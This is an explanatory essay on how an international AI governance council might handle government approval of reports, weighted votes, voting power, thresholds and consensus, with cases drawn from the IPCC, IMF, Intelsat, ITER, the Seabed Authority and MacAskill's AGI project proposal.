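Governments can also use approval to remove findings that might weaken their position in negotiations. In Berlin in April 2014, they cut figures from a summary that grouped emissions by countries' income, because the groupings could have affected talks about who should reduce emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead one of the chapters, complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers.

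Approval also takes time. Oweke notes that a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more political. The March 2023 session in Interlaken ran two days over schedule. The equivalent body for biodiversity needs about three years per assessment. In its July report, the AI panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

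Most of an IPCC cycle goes into writing and review, however, so an AI council could keep government approval and shorten those stages. The greater danger of government approval is that one government could delay an urgent text. If the brief on the OpenAI incident had needed every government's approval, the United States could have contested each sentence about one of its leading companies, or waited until the subject was no longer news.

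### A council of states beside the experts

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to give governments a say without giving each of them a veto. Their proposal, written for an Oxford research group, responded to a March 2025 UN draft that paired 20 experts with a committee of 40 individuals elected by the General Assembly. They proposed replacing the 40 individuals with 40 member states, which the Assembly would elect for three years. Each region would have a few guaranteed seats, and the leading AI countries would always be members by custom.

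Under their plan, 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report. Four working groups would supply them with material, and each group could include up to three people with industry ties. The council of states would approve the list of experts at the start and the report at the end. It would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority. A state that disliked a passage could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take two thirds of the council. The three scholars compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. They justify departing from the IPCC's consensus rule by arguing that an annual report leaves little time for bargaining and that the subject goes well beyond science.

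If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to agree to change a sentence, so a single hostile government could not delete a finding or delay the report for long. But the plan gives a large majority more power over the science than governments have in the IPCC, where the authors can insist that a sentence match the chapters. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the Group of 77 and China would have about 28 seats, enough to rewrite any passage, including one about Chinese models, if they voted together. Fourteen states could also block approval of the whole report.

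A council could keep the experts in control of its report by letting states add footnotes but not amend the text. Governments would then feel less ownership of the report, but readers could see which states objected to what. Too much footnote text would make the report hard to read, so the charter might limit the length of footnotes.

The UN's final resolution created a single panel of individuals instead of adopting either version of the two-body plan. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

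### Publishing without unanimity

The AI panel took its approach to dissent from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN advisory body's 2024 report. That body's 39 members said they broadly agreed with the text but did not expect any member to endorse every point. The panel repeated the statement almost word for word, including the description of agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

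With this formula, one member cannot block a report by refusing to sign, and a member who rejects a paragraph does not have to resign over it. It works well for a document like the advisory body's, which mainly recommended new institutions, because readers could judge those ideas for themselves. It works less well for scientific findings. If a minister reads that we lack reliable ways to control advanced AI, they cannot tell whether one member doubts it or fifteen do.

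The more than 100 experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) also had full discretion over its content, although 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Governments requested the report series at the first AI summit, in 2023.

This series has been more open about disputes between experts. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts thought people were likely to lose control of AI within several years, some thought it implausible, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Such a passage is more informative for governments than a general disclaimer, but it doesn't include how many experts held each view.

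Governments can also check the two international reports against each other, but they should give agreement between them less weight than agreement between independent teams. Bengio leads both groups, and the UN panel's first report cites the Safety Report several times, including on loss of control.

A panel could reveal the spread of opinion without naming anyone. The committee that sets US interest rates has done this since 2012 by publishing a chart in which each anonymous dot is one official's forecast. The AI panel could poll its 40 members this way on questions such as whether current safeguards would contain the next generation of agents. The results would need careful explanation, because the UN chose members partly for regional and gender balance, and a split of 25 to 15 would not prove the majority right. They would still show what the panel means by consensus, which is what the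 Umeå group asked.

Governments cannot edit the report, but they can still influence the panel through its funding and its terms of reference. The panel depends on voluntary contributions, and its first report acknowledges Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, without listing amounts. Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled fund, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during the session that begins in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due in May 2027, so governments will be able to read it before they decide whether the panel continues.

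## Equal and weighted votes

The 40 scientists on the UN's AI panel count equally, whatever their country, and most international organisations treat their member states the same way. Forethought's overview of voting structures cites a dataset of 266 organisations, of which only about a fifth used weighted voting, where some members have more votes than others. Those that did include development banks, which need money from rich members, and commodity organisations, which can base votes on how much coffee or tin each member trades.

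Equal votes cause little trouble when decisions aren't binding. The large powers expected to be outvoted in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure that most of its resolutions would only be recommendations. An AI council that could stop a training run would make binding decisions, so its founders might have to offer the leading AI states extra votes to get them to join. The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining and gives each member one vote. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, though American senators have also objected to the royalties that companies would pay.

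Giving some members extra votes can make others less willing to carry out decisions. A state that expects to lose every important vote has little reason to spend money on enforcing the results.

### What votes can depend on

Weighting votes by population makes them more proportional to the number of people affected, but concentrates them in a few large states. Votes can also be weighted by the size of a member's economy or by what it pays into the organisation. Basing votes on contributions encourages members to pay, but leaves poor countries with very little say. Weighting by usage suits an organisation that provides a service, because the members that depend on it most get the most control. For AI, computing power is probably the nearest equivalent to the trade figures used by commodity organisations, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

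A council can soften any of these weights with basic votes, an equal number that every member receives on top of its weighted votes. The World Bank's main lending arm does this. The figures in the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* fit a simple formula:

votes = 857 + number of shares

Afghanistan has 506 shares and Argentina has 30,571. Each also gets 857 basic votes, which brings Afghanistan to 1,363 votes and Argentina to 31,428. Argentina has 60 times as many shares as Afghanistan but only 23 times as many votes. Even so, basic votes raise Afghanistan only from 0.02 percent of the shares to 0.05 percent of the votes.

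A charter should set basic votes as a percentage of the total, because a fixed number becomes a smaller share as weighted votes grow. The IMF gave each member 250 basic votes in 1944, and these made up about 11 percent of all votes. Members' weighted votes then grew with their financial quotas, while the 250 stayed the same. By the 2000s basic votes had shrunk to about 2 percent of the total. A reform that took effect in 2011 fixed them at 5.5 percent.

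### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the outcome. Suppose an AI council has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A proposal then passes only if A and at least one other member vote for it, so B and C have equal voting power.

| Members in favour | Votes | Result | Members the group cannot lose |
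|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | Passes | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Passes | A and C |
| B and C | 50 | Fails | None |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes | A |

The Banzhaf index turns this into a number. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published it in 1965. It counts the winning groups in which a member is critical, meaning that the group would lose without that member:

Banzhaf index = winning groups in which the member is critical ÷ the sum of these counts for all members

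A is critical three times and B and C once each, for a total of five. A therefore has 60 percent of the voting power, and B and C have 20 percent each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each is critical only when it is A's sole partner.

A small change to the threshold can redistribute power. If a proposal needs 52 votes, A and C can no longer pass it together. A and B then each have 50 percent of the power, and C's vote never affects the result.

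Banzhaf had in mind the governing board of Nassau County, near New York City, where six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, and none could pass without two of them, so the member with 21 votes had no power. Luxembourg had the same problem in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 it had one vote in the Council of Ministers, the other five members had four or two each, and most proposals that went to a weighted vote needed 12. Luxembourg could change the result on these proposals only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because their votes always added up to an even number.

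The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but governments vote with their allies. If A and C in the example are rivals that never agree, C's 20 percent is worthless and A needs B's votes. The index is therefore most useful for checking a draft charter for members like Luxembourg, whose votes can never change the result, and much less useful for predicting who will win.

### The square-root rule

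Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, had worked out essentially the same measure in 1946. He wanted to know how much voting power each nation should have in a world assembly if every citizen was to have the same influence.

Penrose imagined a vote in two stages. Citizens vote at home, and their delegate then votes with the national majority. A citizen's influence on the assembly is the chance of deciding the vote at home, multiplied by the chance that the country decides the vote in the assembly. If everyone at home votes as if by tossing a coin, the first chance is roughly

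√(2 ÷ (π × number of voters))

Each person's chance of deciding the result is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and about 1 in 39,600 with a billion. The electorate is 1,000 times larger, but the chance is only about 32 times smaller, because the square root of 1,000 is 31.6. To make up for this, the larger country needs about 32 times the voting power of the smaller one. Under this rule, India would have about 400 votes for each of Tuvalu's, compared with 158,000 if votes were weighted by population.

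Penrose's rule concerns voting power, but a charter can only assign votes. Voting power is roughly proportional to votes when a council has many members and none is dominant. In 2006 the physicist Karol Życzkowski and the mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński calculated that square-root weights would give European Union members almost exactly the voting power Penrose's rule requires if a decision needed about 62 percent of the total weight. Poland pressed for such weights in 2007, under the slogan "square root or death", but the other governments kept a rule based on population itself.

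The coin-tossing assumption is the weakest part of the argument. In a 2004 article, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested it on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that a voter's chance of being decisive is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root. Opinion tends to move across a whole electorate at once, so large electorates produce fewer very close results than coin-tossing would. By Penrose's reasoning, that would justify votes in proportion to population.

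Penrose also assumed that delegates follow a majority of their citizens. Citizens in China cannot vote for a national government, so there is no such vote for a delegate to follow. An AI council could still adopt square-root weights as a compromise between counting states and counting people, but it would be hard to defend them as the only fair system.

### How Intelsat limited its largest member

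Intelsat set up and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States founded it in 1964 with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

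Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1 percent, but the usual figure of 61 percent fits the treaty better. Existing members' shares shrank in proportion as new members joined, but the newcomers could take no more than 17 percent in total. At that limit, an American share of 61 percent would have fallen to 50.6 percent, still a majority, while a share of 60.1 percent would have fallen to just under half.

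If the members could not agree unanimously, a majority of votes settled ordinary matters, so the United States, which held a majority, could decide those alone. Article V of the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required more votes for 14 matters, including budgets, contracts and launches. These needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support.

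After 60 days without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly that many, at least until new members diluted their shares, so European members could delay a satellite contract but not block it forever. An AI council could use a similar clause when delay would be harmful, although 60 days is a long time to wait for a decision about a training run that may finish in three months.

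The members took most decisions unanimously, but the weights may still have mattered, because a government that knows it would lose a vote may settle for a small concession.

The founders also agreed in advance to renegotiate. The United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms, and its partners got a promise of a conference to negotiate permanent ones. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. Member states also gained an assembly in which each had one vote.

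### The IMF and the fusion project ITER

IMF votes depend mainly on quotas, the sums that members commit to the fund. A formula guides the negotiations over them:

quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each quantity is the member's share of the world total. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much those payments and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent of 0.95 slightly raises the shares of small economies once all shares are scaled to add up to 100 percent.

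The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund and 4.22 percent of the world's people, according to Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that major decisions need 70 or 85 percent of the votes. The other members have a combined 83.51 percent, so nothing that needs 85 percent can pass without the United States. Amendments to the founding treaty originally needed 80 percent. Members raised this to 85 percent in 1978, as the American share was falling towards a fifth, which preserved the American veto.

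Tricontinental calculates that the IMF's votes make one person in the rich North count for nine in the South. Defenders can answer that the North supplies most of the money. But the United States' veto also covers changes to quotas, so Congress was able to delay the 2010 reform for five years. If a council lets its most overweighted member block changes to the weights, the old weights may remain long after the facts behind them have changed.

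ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, bases votes on contributions. Europe has 45.6 percent, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have about 9.1 percent each. If decisions needed only a simple majority of these votes, Europe could win with any one partner, and the other six could outvote it only if they all agreed. Europe's Banzhaf index would be 84 percent, nearly twice its share of the votes.

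In practice the weights have much less effect, because the budget, the choice of director-general, new members and amendments all need unanimity. On most other issues the council first tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, holds a weighted vote, according to the treaty clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. The council's own rules set the threshold for these votes, and members must adopt those rules unanimously (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). As host, Europe must also agree to any decision on safety and licensing at the site. A joint AI laboratory would probably need a similar clause, since few governments would let foreign states set the safety rules for a data centre on their territory.

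### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) uses Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain.

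The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and votes would depend on equity, meaning shares in the project.

| Shareholder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | States yes, companies no |

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China could buy shares but not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the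 United States would refuse to accept it as one.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. If all shares count, the United States would have 52 percent of the vote and could decide them alone. The other founders' votes would never change the result, so their Banzhaf index would be zero.

The main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine) for major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it. How much this restrains the United States depends on which shares count in the total.

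| Shares in the total | American share | What the United States still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | 14.7 percentage points |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders only | 77.6% | Nothing |

If all shares count, the founders together have 67 percent, just over two thirds, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision unless other shareholders voted for it. If only founders' shares count, the United States passes the two-thirds test by itself and needs only the agreement of five other founders. Its Banzhaf index would then be 25 percent, and each other founder's would be 9 percent. The required number of founders, rather than the weights, would determine nearly all of this distribution of power.

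The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the count and requires only two thirds of "vote share", which is proportional to equity, for major decisions. Companies cannot vote, but the draft does not specify whether their shares, or shares that nobody has bought, stay in the total. If those shares are excluded and non-members have no votes either, the United States could make every major decision alone until other states, which would start with no equity, bought more than 11 percent of it. The draft's list of major decisions is also longer. It includes choosing the AI company, judging which countries are in good standing and amending the treaty, so on this reading the United States could lawfully change the agreement meant to restrain it.

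This is probably a drafting mistake, since MacAskill says a main aim is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. Two sentences would fix it, one keeping all shares in the total and another restoring the count of founders. The plan also has physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and if the technology allows, the AI model would stay encrypted unless six founders agreed to unlock it. The United States would then need five partners to use the model, even if it had won the vote alone.

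MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join on worse terms, and because the most likely alternative is American dominance without partners. By joining, it would share costs with its partners and get secure supplies of chips. The allies would have some leverage if they negotiated together, since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill also thinks a group of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country.

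He holds these views tentatively. He worries that an international project would be slow and badly run, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

The nine founders have about 770 million people, or 9 percent of humanity. India has 18 percent of the world's people, but its share of the reserved equity would be about 0.9 percent even if every country were in good standing. MacAskill concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control.

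That defence depends on whether the United States would really refuse a smaller share. The history of Intelsat gives some support to both answers. The United States insisted on a majority in 1964 but accepted a 40 percent cap nine years later, when the system was already working. The terms in MacAskill's draft are likewise interim, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. But a country that controlled the first AGI might have much less reason to renegotiate than the United States had with Intelsat.

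The exclusion is also a practical problem, because the plan works only if outsiders stop training frontier models. The rival to Intelsat that the Soviet Union launched in 1971 stayed small. But China already has strong AI companies and its own chipmakers, so a Chinese rival would start from a much better position.

### Votes by computing power

MacAskill would have the American share negotiated in advance, but a council could instead calculate shares from each country's AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates this power from customs records and production data. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. India has 1.6 percent of the world total, according to an October 2026 explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

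| Basis for votes | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Square root of population | about 2% | about 5% | about 5% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| IMF votes | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| AI computing power | 72% | 10% | 1.6% |

With 72 percent of the votes, the United States alone could pass any decision that required a simple or two-thirds majority. Even under the IMF's 85 percent threshold, China could not block a decision, because the United States and the other members would together hold 90 percent.

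The result also depends on whether the council counts chips or computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Epoch AI's figures, reports that China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. China would have to disclose those chips to get votes for them.

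A council would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the votes of the country where it stands, its owner's country or the country of the company that uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that location determines neither ownership nor access. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rule based on ownership would give the United States votes for those companies' data centres in Europe and Asia.

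Fixed voting weights based on computing power would soon be out of date because countries' shares change quickly. Banyan Hill puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share of the world's AI supercomputers by performance was about 20 percent at the start of 2019, 40 percent at the start of 2022 and 15 percent in March 2025, although *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that the peak may reflect poor data. If votes had been fixed using the early 2022 shares, China would have had more than twice its proper weight three years later, and its weight might have been inaccurate even in 2022.

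Voting weights based on computing capacity would also go out of date quickly. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old. The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years. If an AI council updated its weights every five years, then just before each update they would be based on chips that made up only about 1 percent of the total stock.

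Shares need not change much if every country builds at the same pace. But if the United States started with 72 percent and got only half of the next year's new capacity, its share would fall to 59 percent, and it could no longer win a two-thirds vote alone. A council could update the weights every few months, but members would then gain votes by buying chips, and a state that obeyed a limit on computing power would lose votes to one that broke it.

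Basic votes would help only if they made up a large share of the total. In a council of all 193 UN members, they would have to make up about 31 percent of all votes just to bring the United States below half. At the IMF, they make up 5.5 percent. A 40 percent cap like Intelsat's would reduce the US share further. But if the other members shared the remaining votes in proportion to their computing power, China's share would rise from 10 to 21 percent, which would make it hard to persuade the US government to accept the cap.

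## Majorities, consensus and vetoes

A council has to set a threshold for passing proposals, however it distributes votes among its members. A low threshold lets the council act quickly but makes each member more likely to lose a vote on something it considers vital. A high threshold reduces that risk but lets a few members block proposals that the rest support.

### Two kinds of cost

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing which proposals would come up. The person wants the rule with the lowest total cost:

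total cost = expected harm from being outvoted + cost of reaching decisions

The risk that a group will impose a harmful decision on a member falls as the voting threshold rises, and disappears at unanimity because any member can refuse. The effort needed to reach agreement rises with the threshold, and rises steeply near unanimity, because the last few members know that nothing can pass without them and can hold out for a reward. This reasoning gives no special status to a threshold of one half. A group should use a high threshold for decisions that could seriously harm a member and a low one for routine business. An AI council might choose its meeting dates by simple majority but require a much larger majority to close a laboratory.

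The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that unanimity protects people only from the group's actions, though its failure to act can also harm them. If one government vetoes a limit on training runs and a dangerous run goes ahead, the other members' own vetoes do not protect them.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, examined the same problem among states. They argue that the main obstacle is designing a system that allows efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests, more than the selfishness of great powers. According to Forethought, they predict that states with similar interests will accept lower thresholds because being outvoted harms them less, and that patient states will accept them because they can lose today and expect to win later. The members of a council that included the United States, China and many poorer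 countries would have very different interests, so by this reasoning they would insist on a high threshold.

Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes for a total price equal to the square of the number bought. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so members buy many votes only on matters they care about strongly. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual for organisations to adopt soon.

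### How often a proposal would pass

Suppose that each member of a council agrees to a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that everyone agrees is

0.9^(number of members)

For 15 members this is about 21 percent, so a unanimity rule would block roughly four out of five proposals that nearly everyone likes. The table compares other rules and adds a column for controversial proposals, which each member is equally likely to accept or reject.

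| Rule | Chance of passing if each member agrees with probability 0.9 | If the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of 15 (8 votes) | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| Two thirds of 15 (10 votes) | 99.8% | 15% |
| Three quarters of 15 (12 votes) | 94% | 1.8% |
| Two members, each with a veto | 81% | 25% |
| UN Security Council (9 of 15, including all 5 permanent members) | 59% | 2.6% |
| Unanimity of 15 | 21% | 0.003% |
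| Unanimity of 38 | 2% | Almost zero |

A council of 38, the size of the World AI Cooperation Organization, would have an even chance of unanimity only if each member had about a 98 percent chance of agreeing. The last column shows that, on a controversial proposal, two members with vetoes reach agreement more often than two thirds of a 15-member council does, so a small council with vetoes may be less prone to deadlock than a larger one with a supermajority rule.

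Governments do not decide independently. If the 15 members formed three blocs of five that always voted together, the council would in effect have three members. The chance of unanimity would rise from 21 to 73 percent. The chance of a two-thirds majority would fall slightly, to 97 percent, because two of the three blocs would have to agree.

Governments also bargain. One that dislikes a limit on training runs may accept it in return for a later starting date or better access to chips, which makes agreement more likely than the table indicates. But when every vote is necessary, a government that already likes the proposal can pretend to object and ask for a concession too.

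A member's power to hold out also depends on how much the others need it. In the early 1990s, some members of the world's main trade agreement, GATT, resisted new obligations. As Forethought recounts, the large trading powers planned to leave and sign a new treaty, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Any country that wanted to keep its trade benefits with them had to sign too. Some members complained of coercion, but their right to refuse changes to the old agreement gave them little leverage once the large trading powers had left it.

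### What surveys of organisations have found

Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton compiled a dataset of international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. They found no significant link with how democratic the founding members were.

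An AI council with power over training runs would resemble a security organisation, because members could lose a great deal in one vote. But if it were open to every state, it would have far too many members for unanimity to work well. The dataset is only a rough guide here, because it gives each organisation a single label, and many organisations use one rule for their budget and another for amendments.

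Diana Panke, Gurur Polat and Franziska Hohlstein (2022) came closer to measuring results by asking about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations to rate their own organisation. Organisations with consensus rules tended to get lower ratings for solving problems, while those with independent secretariats and real discussion among members tended to get higher ones. This agrees with the theory that high thresholds make decisions harder, but the survey measured opinions, and the organisations may differ in other ways that affect the ratings. For example, governments might choose consensus where they expect bitter disagreements, and such a body would probably struggle under any voting rule. Delegates may also give an organisation little credit for a modest decision that every government later carries out.

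### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human approval. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether they should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

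Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating a rule book for "killer robots". About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker compromise, under which governments will spend two more years developing an instrument and the experts may recommend whether to make it a binding protocol.

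If each of the 128 parties had agreed independently with a probability of 0.9, the chance of consensus would have been about 1 in 720,000. They reached consensus because they could keep weakening the text until nobody objected. Opposition in a consensus forum therefore often leads to a vague agreement rather than an open failure. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) points out that any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

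A hundred countries would be 78 percent of the parties, enough for a three-quarters majority. Support is wider at the UN General Assembly, where 163 states voted in committee in October for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But a resolution cannot bind the military powers, and neither can a treaty they refuse to join. The compromise at least keeps them in the talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

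Moving a text from a forum that requires consensus to one that votes can break a deadlock, but a state that opposed the text may still be able to keep it from taking effect. In 1996 India blocked consensus on a ban on all nuclear test explosions at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still has not come into force, because 44 named states, including India, must ratify it first and not all of them have done so. An AI treaty that required ratification by every state with advanced data centres would let each of them stop it from coming into force, whatever voting rule its council used afterwards.

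### Consensus first, then a vote

Many charters, including the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement (Article 7), ask members to seek consensus and allow a vote if they fail. Magliveras explains that the Council can make decisions only when at least two thirds of all members are present. If they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two thirds of the members present and voting.

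If all 38 founding members ratified, the quorum would be 26. If exactly 26 members took part and all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough, so slightly less than half the membership could decide for everyone. Abstentions would further lower the number of votes needed.

Magliveras is more worried about the organization's first months. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and in a council of three, two members make a quorum. He warns that one vote could then pass a decision and that the organization would become a bilateral arrangement. But one vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. He also says a council of 29 could pass a decision with as few as 13 votes, but two thirds of its 20-member quorum is 13.3, so it would need 14.

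The underlying problem remains after these corrections. China and Russia were the first to approve the agreement. In a council of those two and one other state, they could meet without the third member and adopt anything they agreed on. They could settle the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most signatories had a vote. Later members would need a two-thirds majority to change those decisions. A higher ratification requirement would have avoided this but delayed the start.

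The high seas treaty, which protects marine life beyond national waters, needed 60 ratifications to take effect. It took effect in January 2026 and has 104 parties, according to David Willima and colleagues in allAfrica. They warn that early procedural decisions tend to last, and advise African governments to prepare carefully for the treaty's first conference in January 2027.

If consensus fails, the majority the treaty requires depends on the subject. Two thirds of the parties can decide by secret ballot where to put the secretariat, which China, Chile and Belgium are competing to host. Rules on sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources, which companies may use in medicines, require three quarters, which gives more protection to states that could lose money.

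It also makes blocs more powerful. Africa has 22 of the 104 parties. If every party voted, 27 could block a three-quarters majority, so the African parties, voting together, would need five allies. Blocking a two-thirds majority would take 35 parties. If the 32 African states still outside the treaty joined, Africa would have about 40 percent of the parties and could block either kind of majority without allies.

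As at Intelsat, the prospect of a vote can influence negotiations even if members never hold one. Governments that expect to win may also offer concessions, because they need the losers to carry out the decision. But someone must judge when consensus has failed, and a chair with that power may favour whichever side has the votes. The high seas treaty gives this judgement to the parties when they create protected areas. They must decide by a two-thirds vote that they have exhausted all efforts at consensus before they can adopt the measure by a three-quarters vote.

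Consensus can also give small states less influence than it appears to. At the WTO, a few large economies have often negotiated texts in small "Green Room" meetings before presenting them to everyone else. Willima and colleagues recall that African ministers protested against this practice in Seattle in 1999 and refused to join the consensus, and that the talks collapsed. Although the ministers could block a text they opposed, they had little chance to improve it. An AI council could reduce this problem by requiring the chair to circulate drafts to every member before the small meetings begin.

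A council can also add powers in stages. Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that differing interests often cause deadlock at the International Atomic Energy Agency. He proposes starting an AI organisation with a framework treaty and adding obligations in later protocols as members agree to them. A facility for testing frontier models, for example, could have its own protocol and voting rule. Willing states could then begin sooner, but the states building the most dangerous systems might sign the framework and skip the protocols.

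### Separate majorities and reversed votes

A concurrent majority protects a group of members without giving each of them a veto. On the 36-member council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, most decisions on important matters need two thirds of the votes and fail if a majority of any one of four chambers opposes them. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and countries that export the same minerals from land each have a chamber of four members. The developing countries in the council's remaining seats form the fourth chamber.

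Three members of a four-seat chamber can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 support, but one member cannot. If each member agreed independently with a probability of 0.9, about 99 percent of proposals would pass. If each chamber instead voted as a block, with the same probability of agreeing, only 66 percent would pass. The rule has the most effect when a proposal threatens an interest that all members of a chamber share, as intended.

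For AI, one chamber could represent states that build frontier models, another those that supply chips, and a third all other states. A limit on training runs would then need broad support in all three. But the chamber for frontier developers might contain only the United States and China. Each would then have a veto if a tie blocked a decision; otherwise the chamber could block one only when both states opposed it. MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project also uses a concurrent majority, requiring a majority of votes and a majority of founders.

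When a company or state applies to the seabed council for a mining contract and the council's legal and technical experts recommend approval, the application succeeds unless two thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, votes against it. A high threshold usually makes it harder for the council to act, but here it makes it harder to refuse an applicant. A council that licensed training runs would have to be careful with such a rule, because a developer with the experts' support could get a risky run approved if just one chamber lacked a majority against it.

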